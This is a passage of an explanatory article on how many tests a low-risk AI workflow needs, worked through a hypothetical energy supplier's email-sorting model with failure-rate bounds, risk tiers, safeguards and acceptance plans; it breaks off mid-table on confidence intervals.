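# How many tests a low-risk AI workflow needs, and when someone independent should check it

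## What it means to assure an AI workflow, and why the number of tests matters

AI assurance is the practice of establishing, with evidence, whether people can rely on an AI system for a given purpose. The term comes from accountancy, as the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* notes, and spread to cyber security and quality management. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. Assurance therefore requires a claim that a test result could show to be false, unlike "The AI works well." In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated period and under stated conditions.

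In an ordinary office, the claim is usually about an AI workflow, which is a model together with the prompts, data, tools and human steps used to do one defined task. The standard similarly counts people and operating procedures as parts of a system. Many such workflows look low-risk, meaning that their plausible failures are minor, quick to notice and easy to reverse. Deciding how much testing justifies relying on one takes both judgement and arithmetic, and people tend to get the arithmetic wrong.

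### An energy supplier's inbox

A hypothetical energy supplier receives 2,000 customer emails a week. A language model sorts each one into one of eight queues (billing, meter readings, tariffs, moving home, payment difficulties, complaints, power cuts, emergencies) and drafts a short summary. Staff work through the queues, read the summary first and write the replies themselves.

Two things count as a failure. The first is sending an email to the wrong queue. A colleague then opens it, sees that it belongs elsewhere and moves it, which takes perhaps three minutes. The second is a misleading summary, meaning one that would lead somebody who read nothing else to do the wrong thing. For example, "Customer asks about latest bill" is misleading if the customer has cancelled the direct debit in protest. Clumsy wording is not a failure. Each kind of failure has its own rate, the share of real uses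 in which it happens, and the supplier can infer little about summaries from a good result for queues.

About once a week, a customer emails to report a smell of gas, even though the supplier tells customers to phone the emergency line. If the model files that message under billing, it may sit there for two days. This error counts the same as a misfiled meter reading in the failure rate for the whole inbox, so that rate alone can't show whether gas messages are handled safely. Ordinary sampling will rarely find a gas message either. If one email in 2,000 reports gas, a random sample of 100 contains none about 95% of the time.

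A usable claim for the rest of the inbox might be that the workflow will put no more than 2% of emails in the wrong queue over the next three months. That is 40 emails a week, or two hours of staff time. The 2% is the tolerable failure rate, the highest rate the responsible person will accept, and that person has to set it before anyone sees results.

### A good model is not yet a good workflow

Model developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key or marking scheme. A high score doesn't show that a model will handle the inbox well. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on existing models, and distinguishes evaluating the model from evaluating the whole product in its setting. Several interviewees used public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, which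 seems sensible. None reported running the big benchmark suites to judge a finished product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

No benchmark contains the supplier's eight queues. Even with an excellent model, the workflow can fail because the surrounding software cuts off long emails after the first page, or because the prompt still lists a queue that closed in March. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends testing the application from end to end and then its components, since a correct output can hide an earlier fault, such as a search that fetched the wrong documents. It accepts a public benchmark if it is well designed and represents the application's own context, but rejects a single passing mark for all applications. The US National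 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking a similar approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

Average accuracy also leaves out things that matter in daily use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, scoring them on whether they gave the same result on repeated runs, still worked after small changes to the input, and gave usable warning of their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed but reliability improved only a little. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap, but accuracy still doesn't distinguish a workflow that always misfiles emails about moving home from one that misfiles the same number of emails at random,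 even though the first is much easier to live with.

### What twenty clean runs are worth

Suppose the supplier's team tries the workflow on 20 emails and all 20 land in the right queue. The workflow could still have a 5% failure rate, which would mean misfiling 100 emails a week. At that rate, each email has a 95% chance of passing, so the chance that all 20 pass is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

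| True failure rate | Misfiled emails per week | Chance that 20 out of 20 tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 82% |
| 5% | 100 | 36% |
| 10% | 200 | 12% |
| 14% | 280 | 5% |
| 20% | 400 | 1% |

The table also shows that the team can fairly rule out a true failure rate of 20%, because 20 clean tests would then be very unlikely, but it cannot rule out 5%. By convention, testers draw the line at the failure rate where a result this good would turn up only 5% of the time, which here is just under 14%. This is the upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. It is one-sided because the supplier doesn't mind if the workflow turns out better than expected. The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular workflow is good. A tester who sets bounds this way for many workflows will put the bound at or above the true rate at least 95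 times in 100. With so few tests, a single failure raises the upper bound to about 22%.

The same mistake appears in official guidance. According to a footnote in the IMDA guide, roughly 10,000 prompts will detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 10,000 tests will miss a one-in-10,000 failure 37% of the time, so they give only 63% confidence. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

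The usual error bars don't help much either. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard textbook method usually makes them far too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred cases. In the extreme case, when every test passes, the simplest version of the formula gives an error bar of zero width. Many teams never see an error bar at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that two widely used industry tools, promptfoo and Weave, show no measure of uncertainty, and cites a count that found only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo's own software does not print statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

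All these calculations assume random sampling, meaning every email is equally likely to be chosen. The supplier could number the 16,000 emails from the last eight weeks and have a program pick from them at random. If the project lead instead picks 20 that come to mind, the 14% figure no longer holds, because memorable emails may be easier or harder than the rest.

They also assume that the tests are independent, meaning that once you know the overall failure rate, one result doesn't help you predict the next. Twenty customers' replies to the same price-rise letter are close to one test run 20 times. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small mathematics model and school word problems. The score's standard deviation (its typical swing from one draw of problems to another) was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 different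 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. The ordinary error bars stayed the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

How much this matters depends on how alike the related cases are. In the same paper, coding tasks from one software project had much less in common than variants of one template, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the loss with the word problems. The supplier would have to measure where customer emails fall between these two.

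### From the test to real use

Kaur argues that drawing conclusions about real use from a test requires enough cases, cases that resemble real use, and results that hold beyond the test's exact wording. The paper is about red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but the same conditions apply to testing an AI workflow that handles an inbox.

The arithmetic above is how to judge whether there are enough test cases. With zero failures in 520 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, which at the supplier's volume could still mean eleven or twelve misfiled emails a week.

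Making the test cases resemble real use is harder, because running more tests can't make up for a lack of resemblance. If all the failures occur in one kind of email and the evaluation set contains almost none of that kind, the team could run any number of clean tests and learn nothing about the failure rate in use. A set collected in July, for example, has few emails about power cuts and none about winter bills. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those benchmarks collect attacks on purpose, so some gap from everyday traffic is unsurprising, but the result is still a reason to check for resemblance rather than assume it. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions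 from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The supplier needs the second figure, which is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen.

Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly, even when average accuracy barely moves. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically moved by between 0 and 5%, yet up to 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The models are old by now (GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 are the newest), but *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed 8 to 23% of their answers, with no detectable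 change in accuracy.

By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded prompts, and adds that this does not cover arbitrary rewording. But that study compared overall rates, which also stayed nearly level in the other two studies, so the findings conflict less than they first appear to.

The supplier's customers already phrase things in many different ways, so a random sample of real emails includes much of that variety, and the overall failure rate it gives is probably sound. Any single pass is less trustworthy, because rewording the email could change the result. A workflow that sends "I can smell gas" to the emergency queue may not do the same with "there's an eggy smell by the boiler". This is a particular worry when the team has adjusted its prompt against the test cases. *Acceptance-Test-Driven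 Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) describes teams that tune a prompt until the examples look good. After that, the examples are weak evidence of how the prompt will handle other inputs.

Each condition needs to be addressed separately. If the project team wrote ten thousand test emails itself, in tidy house style, it would have enough tests but would not meet the other two conditions.

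### Too little evidence, and too much

The more common mistake, judging from the available surveys, is approving a workflow after a handful of clean runs. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom began with informal "vibe checks", trying a few inputs and going by feel. The paper rightly defends this as a necessary first step, since an hour of it exposes the crude faults and suggests what to measure. It becomes a problem when no further testing follows. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

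Some of those teams may be less reckless than they sound. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 15 of 20 deployed systems had no curated test set, but their owners relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of versions. In a wider survey, 74% of respondents had people checking outputs. Relying on these checks could be reasonable for the supplier's queues, since the person who opens a misfiled email sees the mistake at once. It is less reasonable for summaries, because somebody who reads only the summary can't notice what it left out.

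The opposite mistake is to demand the level of evidence used in aviation. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Suppose a manager at the supplier asked for proof that the workflow misfiles no more than one email in a million. That would take about three million test cases without a failure, or 29 years of the supplier's email. At a minute each, grading them would take 50,000 hours, to prevent an error that wastes three minutes. One practitioner in the interview study said that evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake".

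Being proportionate can also mean gathering more evidence than a high success rate suggests is needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites a model that stayed within its safety rules 99.9441% of the time in its developer's tests, and notes that this still means over 500 failures per million queries. At that rate, an inbox of 2,000 emails a week would have about one failure a week. The percentage doesn't show whether that failure is a meter reading sent to the tariffs queue, which wastes three minutes, or a mishandled email from a customer who can smell gas.

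## Judging the harm a failure could do and setting the depth of testing

Before the supplier can set a tolerable failure rate, somebody has to work out what harm each failure would do, and to whom. A team leader, someone who answers the emails and someone who handles complaints could do most of this in an afternoon. They don't need test results, and they should do it before testing starts, because a good score would tempt them to dismiss the remaining errors.

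### Rating the failures

The team starts by listing what could go wrong, including obvious failures such as emails sent to the wrong queue and misleading summaries. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may go into use, adds harm from a system that works as intended and harm from people misusing it. For example, the inbox workflow might correctly file every email about payment difficulties in a queue that two part-time staff take nine days to clear, or customers might learn that writing "emergency" gets a faster reply. A test of sorting accuracy would not detect either problem.

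Next, the team identifies who each failure leaves worse off. For most misfiled emails, that is a member of staff. The first estimate of three minutes covered only the colleague who opens the email and moves it. Someone in the second queue then has to read it from the beginning, which brings the total to about five minutes. For a misleading summary, it is usually the customer who is worse off.

The team then rates how bad the harm would be for one person, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon someone would notice. For the inbox, the ratings might look like this.

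| Failure | Who is worse off | Harm to one person | Reach | Can anyone undo it? | Who notices, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter reading goes to the tariffs queue | Staff | Five minutes' work | One email | Yes | Next reader, same day |
| Summary omits a cancelled direct debit | Customer | Wrong bill, perhaps a late fee | One customer | Yes, with a refund | Customer, weeks later |
| "I can't afford to heat the house" goes to billing | Customer | Distress, perhaps days without heat | One household | Partly | Next reader, a day or two later |
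| Software change sends a day's email to a closed queue | Customers | Delay, serious for a few | About 400 customers | Mostly | Nobody, until customers complain |
| Report of a gas smell goes to billing | Household and neighbours | Injury or death | One building or more | No | Next reader, up to two days later |

How quickly a failure needs to be detected depends on how quickly it does harm. Two days is soon enough to catch a wrong meter reading but far too late to catch a gas leak. It is easy to underestimate how many cases a failure can affect, because people tend to picture a mistake as one clerk's slip, while a software fault can repeat on every email until somebody finds it.

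These ratings decide the workflow's tier, and the tier decides the evaluation depth: how many and how varied the test cases are, how often testers repeat them, how hard they try to make the workflow fail, and how carefully people grade the output and check it after launch. Banks make a similar judgement when they rate how material a model is. EU law also puts some uses, such as hiring, in a high-risk category whatever rating the team gives them.

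Nearly every failure in the inbox wastes only five minutes, so the average harm is very small, but the worst plausible failure could kill someone. The team should record both the average harm and the worst plausible harm, and set the tier by the worst.

If every imaginable harm counted as "plausible", every workflow would end up in the top tier. One workable test is whether someone can describe each step from the failure to the harm, using inputs the workflow actually receives. Harm from an unread gas message is plausible because a gas message arrives about once a week and one wrong choice of queue is enough to leave it unread. A misfiled meter reading could lead to a house fire only if several other accidents also happened, so that harm doesn't count as plausible.

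So the inbox isn't low-risk as it stands. The high tier comes from the path that a gas message takes, so most of the extra testing can go there, and the team doesn't have to test meter readings as thoroughly.

### Expected loss, and what an average hides

Srivastava writes the average harm from a given kind of failure as a product:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that the failure causes harm × severity of the harm

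The formula is true by definition, as long as each term is conditional on the ones before it. The work is in estimating the terms, because each needs different evidence. Testers can estimate the chance of failure by running ordinary tests on realistic inputs. To estimate the chance that a failure causes harm, they have to make the workflow fail on purpose and see whether anything catches the mistake. Severity depends on facts about the people affected, which testers can't learn by testing the model.

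All three terms are easy to estimate for everyday misfiling. Every misfiled email takes up five minutes of somebody's time, so the chance of harm is 1 and the severity is five minutes. The operations manager can then calculate the tolerable failure rate from how much time the team can afford to lose. If that is two staff hours a week, the team can tolerate 24 errors in 2,000 emails, or 1.2%. The earlier figure of 2% would take up three hours and 20 minutes a week.

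The same calculation gives a strange result for gas messages. Suppose that one arrives each week, the workflow misfiles 5% of them, one misfiled message in 10,000 leads to a fatal explosion, and the supplier values that loss at £5 million. The expected loss is £25 a week. If staff time costs £20 an hour, everyday misfiling costs £40 a week, so on these invented figures misfiled meter readings are the bigger problem.

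The £25 rests on a guess. If one misfiled message in 1,000 leads to an explosion, the figure is £250 and the ranking reverses, and the supplier has no data to show which figure is right. Adding the two sums also treats a colleague's lost minutes and a stranger's death as amounts of the same thing. Srivastava allows the formula only for harms with a real unit of measurement, such as money or hours of outage, and keeps other harms out of the total.

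The average loss can also be small even when a disaster is possible. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate figure, the stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. The team writes the scenario down but doesn't have to give it a probability. For the inbox, the scenario might be a Friday evening software change that sends every emergency email to a closed queue until Monday, during a cold spell. The supplier then asks whether it and its customers could cope with that weekend.

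Gas messages therefore need their own target. With one gas message a week, the 1.2% error rate that suits the rest of the inbox would mean a misfiled gas message about every 19 months. Even a workflow that misfiled every gas message would add only one error a week to an allowance of 24. A stricter target might be that no more than one gas message in 1,000 goes unread by a trained person for longer than 15 minutes, which would allow one miss in about 19 years. Because this target is based on the harm of a message not being read in time, it also covers a correctly filed message that sits in the emergency queue overnight.

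The supplier can't check that target by waiting for real gas messages, because collecting a long enough run without a failure would take more than half a century. It will need specially written test messages and a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model.

It can also accept more false alarms. Sending a doubtful email to the emergency queue takes only a couple of minutes of staff time, so the workflow should strongly favor doing so. But each false alarm is also a misfiled email, and 30 a week would use up the whole allowance of 24, so the team has to set a separate allowance for them. It also has to cap them, because staff who open 30 a week may start to skim.

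### How strong the evidence has to be

As well as a tolerable failure rate, the supplier needs a standard for how sure it must be that the workflow meets that rate. The usual 95% confidence is only a convention. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the consequences of a wrong decision.

The tester compares the possibility that the system fails at an unacceptable rate with the possibility that it fails at half that rate, which would be acceptable. Before testing, the tester states the odds that the rate is unacceptable. After each test, the tester multiplies the current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result at the unacceptable rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate. A clean run is more likely at the acceptable rate, so it lowers the odds.

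The costs determine how far down they must go. If wrongly approving a bad system costs 100 times as much as needlessly delaying a good one, approval makes sense once the odds of a bad system are no higher than 1 to 100. The clean run must therefore produce a likelihood ratio no greater than this threshold:

threshold = 1 ÷ (cost ratio × prior odds)

With a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the threshold is 0.01, so a clean run must be at most one hundredth as likely from the bad system as from the acceptable one. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean cases when the rate of concern is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

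The failure rate affects the number of cases far more than the cost ratio does. Making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the number of cases by ten, while raising the cost ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it, from 915 to 1,829 at the 1% rate. When the costs are guesses, errors in them therefore affect this rule less than they affect expected loss. If the supplier underestimates the cost of a bad approval by a factor of ten, it will still run about two-thirds of the cases it needs.

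The person who most wants to launch can abuse the prior belief by claiming to be confident in the system, but this again has a limited effect on the number of cases needed. At the 1% rate, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is bad needs 478 clean cases, while someone who puts the chance at 90% needs 1,351.

These counts are also hard to meet in practice because they assume that testing finds no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, which the rule treats as acceptable at the 1% setting, has only about a 1% chance of completing 915 cases without a failure. The logic still works if a few failures occur, but the tester then needs more cases.

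For everyday misfiling, the rule surprisingly lets the supplier approve the workflow before running any tests. Suppose the workflow saves staff 20 hours a week, so delaying a good version for a month wastes 80 hours. Approving a version that misfiles 2.4% of emails adds two hours of work a week, or eight hours if staff notice within a month. The cost ratio is therefore 8/80, or 0.1, and the threshold at even odds is 10. The rule allows approval without testing whenever the threshold is 1 or more.

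That is less reckless than it sounds, because staff see every misfiled email, so the first month of use works as a test. But the calculation includes only the costs someone entered, and nobody entered the gas messages. It also ignores the manager's commitment to a limit of 1.2%. A manager who has promised the team no more than two hours of extra work a week has a reason to test first.

### Schemes that tie depth to risk

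Safety engineers worked out how to match effort to harm long before language models existed. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely operates, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 uses and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

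DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, has five levels based on the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D software 26 and level E software none. Somebody other than the developer must verify 30 of the objectives at level A, but only two at level D.

An energy supplier does not need most of this process, but it can follow the same order. Engineers first judge how serious the consequence of a failure would be, then use that to set the level, and then use the level to determine what evidence is required. They do all of this before anyone knows how well the system performs.

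Newer schemes for AI also account for how much people rely on the model. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for drug makers, combines two ratings. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision would cause. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to that decision compared with other evidence.

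The draft gives two invented examples. In a drug trial, a model's output alone determines which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay for 24 hours of monitoring. A mistake could leave someone at home with a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In a factory, a model checks how full vials are from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. As risk rises, the performance criteria become stricter and the developer must disclose more.

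An email summary has little influence on what staff do if they always open the original, but its influence is high once they get busy and start answering from the summary alone, even though the software hasn't changed. The team should therefore rate influence by watching how staff actually work.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had left the pace of its AI plans uncertain, though the acting commissioner still called AI a top priority. The guidance also excludes internal workflows that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or study results, so even a drug company wouldn't need it for an ordinary inbox workflow.

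Srivastava's proposal, from November 2026, covers what happens after approval in more detail. It sorts each possible path to harm into one of four monitoring tiers. An assessor judges the class of consequence (1 to 4), how many people are exposed, how well the safeguards work, how current the evidence is, and how quickly someone would detect the harm. To choose the tier, the assessor goes down a list of six rules and uses the first that fits.

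The first rule puts a misfiled gas message in the top tier because the consequence is severe, nobody has verified a safeguard, and a gas leak can do harm in less than two days. The default schedule for that tier is a daily check of warning signs, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of the safeguards and an approval that lapses after 90 days. A misfiled meter reading doesn't meet the rules for any higher tier, so it goes in the bottom one, with a monthly check and an annual review.

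The scheme is untested, as Srivastava acknowledges. Srivastava describes the schedules as illustrative defaults and works through only one example, an invented refund agent. Studies still need to test, among other hypotheses, whether two assessors would agree on which consequences are serious.

### Should an authority set the number?

All these AI schemes leave the acceptable failure rate to the people applying them. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that this is the central gap in regulating high-risk AI systems, because the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework both require risk to be acceptable but don't set a numerical limit. They want a public authority to set a maximum failure probability, and the range of inputs it covers, before any testing. The developer would then have to show statistically that the system's failure probability stays below that maximum.

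They model their proposed limit on aviation's, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They also compare it to speed limits, through which society tacitly accepts some road accidents in exchange for mobility. A published failure limit for AI would make the same kind of trade openly, which they consider more honest. If the developer doesn't set the limit, it can't loosen the limit after seeing the test results.

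There is also a technical argument for a stated number. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) points out that an AI system will always make some mistakes, so a single failed test doesn't show that it is defective. Testers can only judge the results as a whole, against a target.

The case for having a number is stronger than the method Levy and Perl propose for checking it. Their method makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often the answer would change, assuming that the model's confidence scores follow a normal distribution. When the changes are random typos in text, language models' scores often break that assumption, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can still be accurate. In one exhaustive check, they came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value.

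The paper's main example, an automatic braking system, is a walk-through, not a trial on a real product. It adopts the one-in-a-billion limit and sets the sample size with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Under that formula, estimating an average failure rate to within one in a billion at 99% confidence takes about two billion billion samples. A regulator could keep the idea of a public limit but drop this way of checking it.

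One argument for relying on judgement instead of fixed numbers is that the same error does different amounts of harm in different settings. A misfiled email wastes five minutes at the energy supplier but could make a law firm's client miss a court deadline, so no authority could set one limit for "email sorting". A numerical limit on rare and grave failures can also be impossible to verify. Even aviation relies less on numbers than it appears to, since DO-178C assigns no failure rate to its software levels and calls for more thorough development and checking instead. The FDA draft leaves both of its ratings to expert judgement, and Srivastava refuses to combine ratings into a score.

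When a harm rating rests on judgement, nobody can show that "medium" is wrong, and the people doing the rating often want the project to go ahead.

For a workflow like the inbox, a limit set by a public authority seems neither likely nor necessary, but the supplier can borrow the separation of roles from Levy and Perl. The operations manager, whose staff will do the re-sorting, sets the 1.2% limit, and the project team has to meet it. Deciding that a missed gas message is grave takes judgement, but the supplier should then write down a number for how often it will accept one.

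### Whether a safeguard should lower the tier

Suppose the supplier adds a filter that sends any email containing phrases such as "smell gas" or "gas leak" straight to emergency staff, whatever the model outputs. The supplier now has to decide whether the workflow belongs in a lower tier.

Letting safeguards lower a workflow's tier gives teams more reason to build them, and it means a workflow where a person checks every output needs less testing than one nobody watches. But if a team can lower its tier just by describing a safeguard, nobody will test whether the safeguard works, because the lower tier doesn't require it.

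The FDA draft and Srivastava disagree less than they appear to about counting safeguards, because both allow one step down and leave the consequence unchanged. In the FDA draft, the factory's sample checks lower the model's influence, which brings the risk down from high to medium, but the consequence stays "high". Srivastava keeps the class of consequence the same however good the safeguards are, but its monitoring rules move a severe failure from the top tier to the second, and never lower, when safeguards are verified, evidence is current and detection is fast.

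In the vial example, it is enough that the manufacturer carries out the sample checks. Srivastava requires more proof, giving a safeguard no credit until somebody has deliberately made the system fail and measured how often the safeguard catches the failure, against a pass mark set beforehand. For human reviewers, that means planting errors in a normal day's work and counting how many the reviewers find.

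The stricter condition suits an office better, because office safeguards are easy to add and easy to overrate. The filter will miss "there's an eggy smell by the boiler", and the model may miss it too. If the model misses 10% of gas messages and the filter misses 20%, 2% will get past both, provided the misses are unrelated. Without evidence of that, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, as Srivastava shows.

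A safeguard can also fail by working too late. A colleague in billing would recognise a gas message at once, but that doesn't protect anyone if the colleague doesn't open it until Monday.

The supplier should leave the severity rating unchanged and use a tested safeguard to decide where to focus testing. If the filter and the emergency staff reliably catch gas messages even when the model is wrong, the team can spend less effort proving that the model is right and more on trying to get gas messages past the filter.

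The table below combines the schemes above into a starting point for choosing how thoroughly to evaluate a workflow. It is not a standard, and nobody has tested whether its cutoffs are in the right places. Each row includes the work in the rows above it.

| Tier | Worst plausible failure | Evaluation depth | In the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Wastes minutes; someone notices quickly and puts it right | A failure limit fixed in advance; a random sample of real inputs; light live sampling | Meter reading in the wrong queue |
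| 2. Moderate | Costs one person money, or causes distress or delay that someone can put right | A separate limit for each kind of failure; repeated runs and reworded cases; a second grader for doubtful outputs | Summary that omits a cancelled direct debit |
| 3. Serious | Does lasting harm to one person, or moderate harm to many at once | Extra cases from the groups most at risk; deliberate attempts to cause failures; a written stress scenario; a reviewer from outside the project team | Customer who can't afford heating goes unanswered; a day's email vanishes into a closed queue |
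| 4. Grave | Could kill, injure or do other severe harm that nobody can undo | A much stricter limit for that failure alone; a safeguard outside the model, tested by making the model fail; an independent check before launch | Report of a gas smell goes unread |

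## Calculating how many test cases are needed

The operations manager will accept up to 1.2% of emails being misfiled. The team must work out how many test emails to run before a good result counts as evidence that the workflow stays within that limit. The calculation is easiest when every test passes.

### When every test passes

Call the true failure rate p. The chance that n independent, randomly chosen emails all pass is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out any failure rate at which that chance is 5% or less:

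(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality and leaves the zero-failure formula:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For the manager's limit, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.988) is −0.01207, so n must be at least 248.1. The team needs to test 249 emails and find no errors.

For mental arithmetic, you can use 3 ÷ p as the approximate number of clean cases needed, and 3 ÷ n as the approximate upper bound after n clean cases. This works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, and 2.996 is very close to 3. Both approximations always err slightly on the cautious side. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983.

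| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

A team that already has its results can rearrange the formula to find the upper bound on the error rate, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 13.9% for 20 clean cases, as found earlier, 5.8% for 50 and 3.0% for 100. At 3.0%, the supplier's inbox could still have 59 misfiled emails a week.

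The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 45 clean cases at 90% confidence, 59 at 95% and 90 at 99%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same formula to software agents in simulated environments, uses 90% confidence and therefore 45 cases. Anyone comparing two test plans should check that they use the same confidence level.

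One set of 249 emails can test both queues and summaries if somebody grades each email for both, but it is too small to test each queue separately. Spread evenly over eight queues, it gives about 31 emails per queue, and even if all 31 pass, that queue's failure rate could still be as high as 9.2%. If the manager wanted the 1.2% limit to hold in every queue, the team would need 249 emails for each, or 1,992 in all.

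### Plans that allow some failures

Requiring a test run with no failures protects the supplier from a bad workflow, but it also rejects many good ones. Under the 59-case plan for ruling out a 5% failure rate, a workflow that truly fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing, even though its failure rate is a fifth of the limit.

The remedy is to run more cases and accept a few failures. An acceptance plan sets the number of cases and the number of failures allowed in advance. Each plan in this table gives a workflow with a 5% failure rate at most a 5% chance of passing, so the plans protect the supplier equally well. They differ in how likely a good workflow is to pass.

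| Failures allowed | Cases to run | Chance that a workflow with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

Quality engineers call the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Teams that calculate a sample size usually consider only the consumer's risk. In an office, the same organisation bears both risks, because if it rejects a good workflow it loses the time the workflow would have saved.

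If the inbox workflow really misfiles 0.5% of emails, well inside the 1.2% limit, it would pass the 249-email plan only 29% of the time. A plan with 523 emails and two permitted failures raises that to 51%, and one with about 1,410 emails and ten permitted failures raises it to 90%. At a minute per email, grading 1,410 takes 23.5 hours, a little more than the 20 hours the workflow is supposed to save each week. The extra grading seems worthwhile to avoid repairing a workflow that already meets the limit.

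The number of test cases needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit, as *CORE-RL* also found. If the workflow misfiles 1.0% of emails instead of 0.5%, a plan that passes it 90% of the time needs well over 20,000 cases. Improving the workflow would then take less work than proving that it is just good enough.

Switching to a larger plan after seeing a failure makes an unreliable workflow more likely to pass. For example, a team might run 59 cases, see one failure, and continue to 93 because that plan allows one. If there are two failures after 93 cases, it continues to 124. This gives the workflow three chances to pass. A workflow with a 5% failure rate passes 7.5% of the time with one extension and 9.3% with two, instead of the intended 5%.

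Extending a test can still make sense if the team uses a method designed for it. *CORE-RL* recommends adding cases only when early results leave the target within reach. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) note that the standard bounds hold only for a sample size fixed beforehand. They use "anytime-valid" bounds, which hold whenever the tester stops but are wider for the same number of cases. For an office team, fixing the plan in advance and sticking to it is simpler.

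Repeated attempts cause the same problem. Suppose the team adjusts the prompt after each failed test and tries again with fresh emails. Even if none of the adjustments helps, a workflow with a 5% failure rate has about a 22% chance of passing the 59-case plan at least once in five attempts. The record should therefore include both the failed and successful attempts.

### Putting a range around a score

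Teams often have a score, such as 48 passes out of 50 (96%), without having set a plan. The true pass rate could be some way above or below that score. Several methods give a 95% range for the true rate, and their results differ most when the sample is small and the score is close to 100%, as in most office tests.

| Method | How it works | Range for 48 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Goes 1.96 standard errors either side of the score | 90.6% to 101.4% |
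| Agresti–Coull | Adds about two passes and two failures, then does the same | 85.8% to 99.7% |
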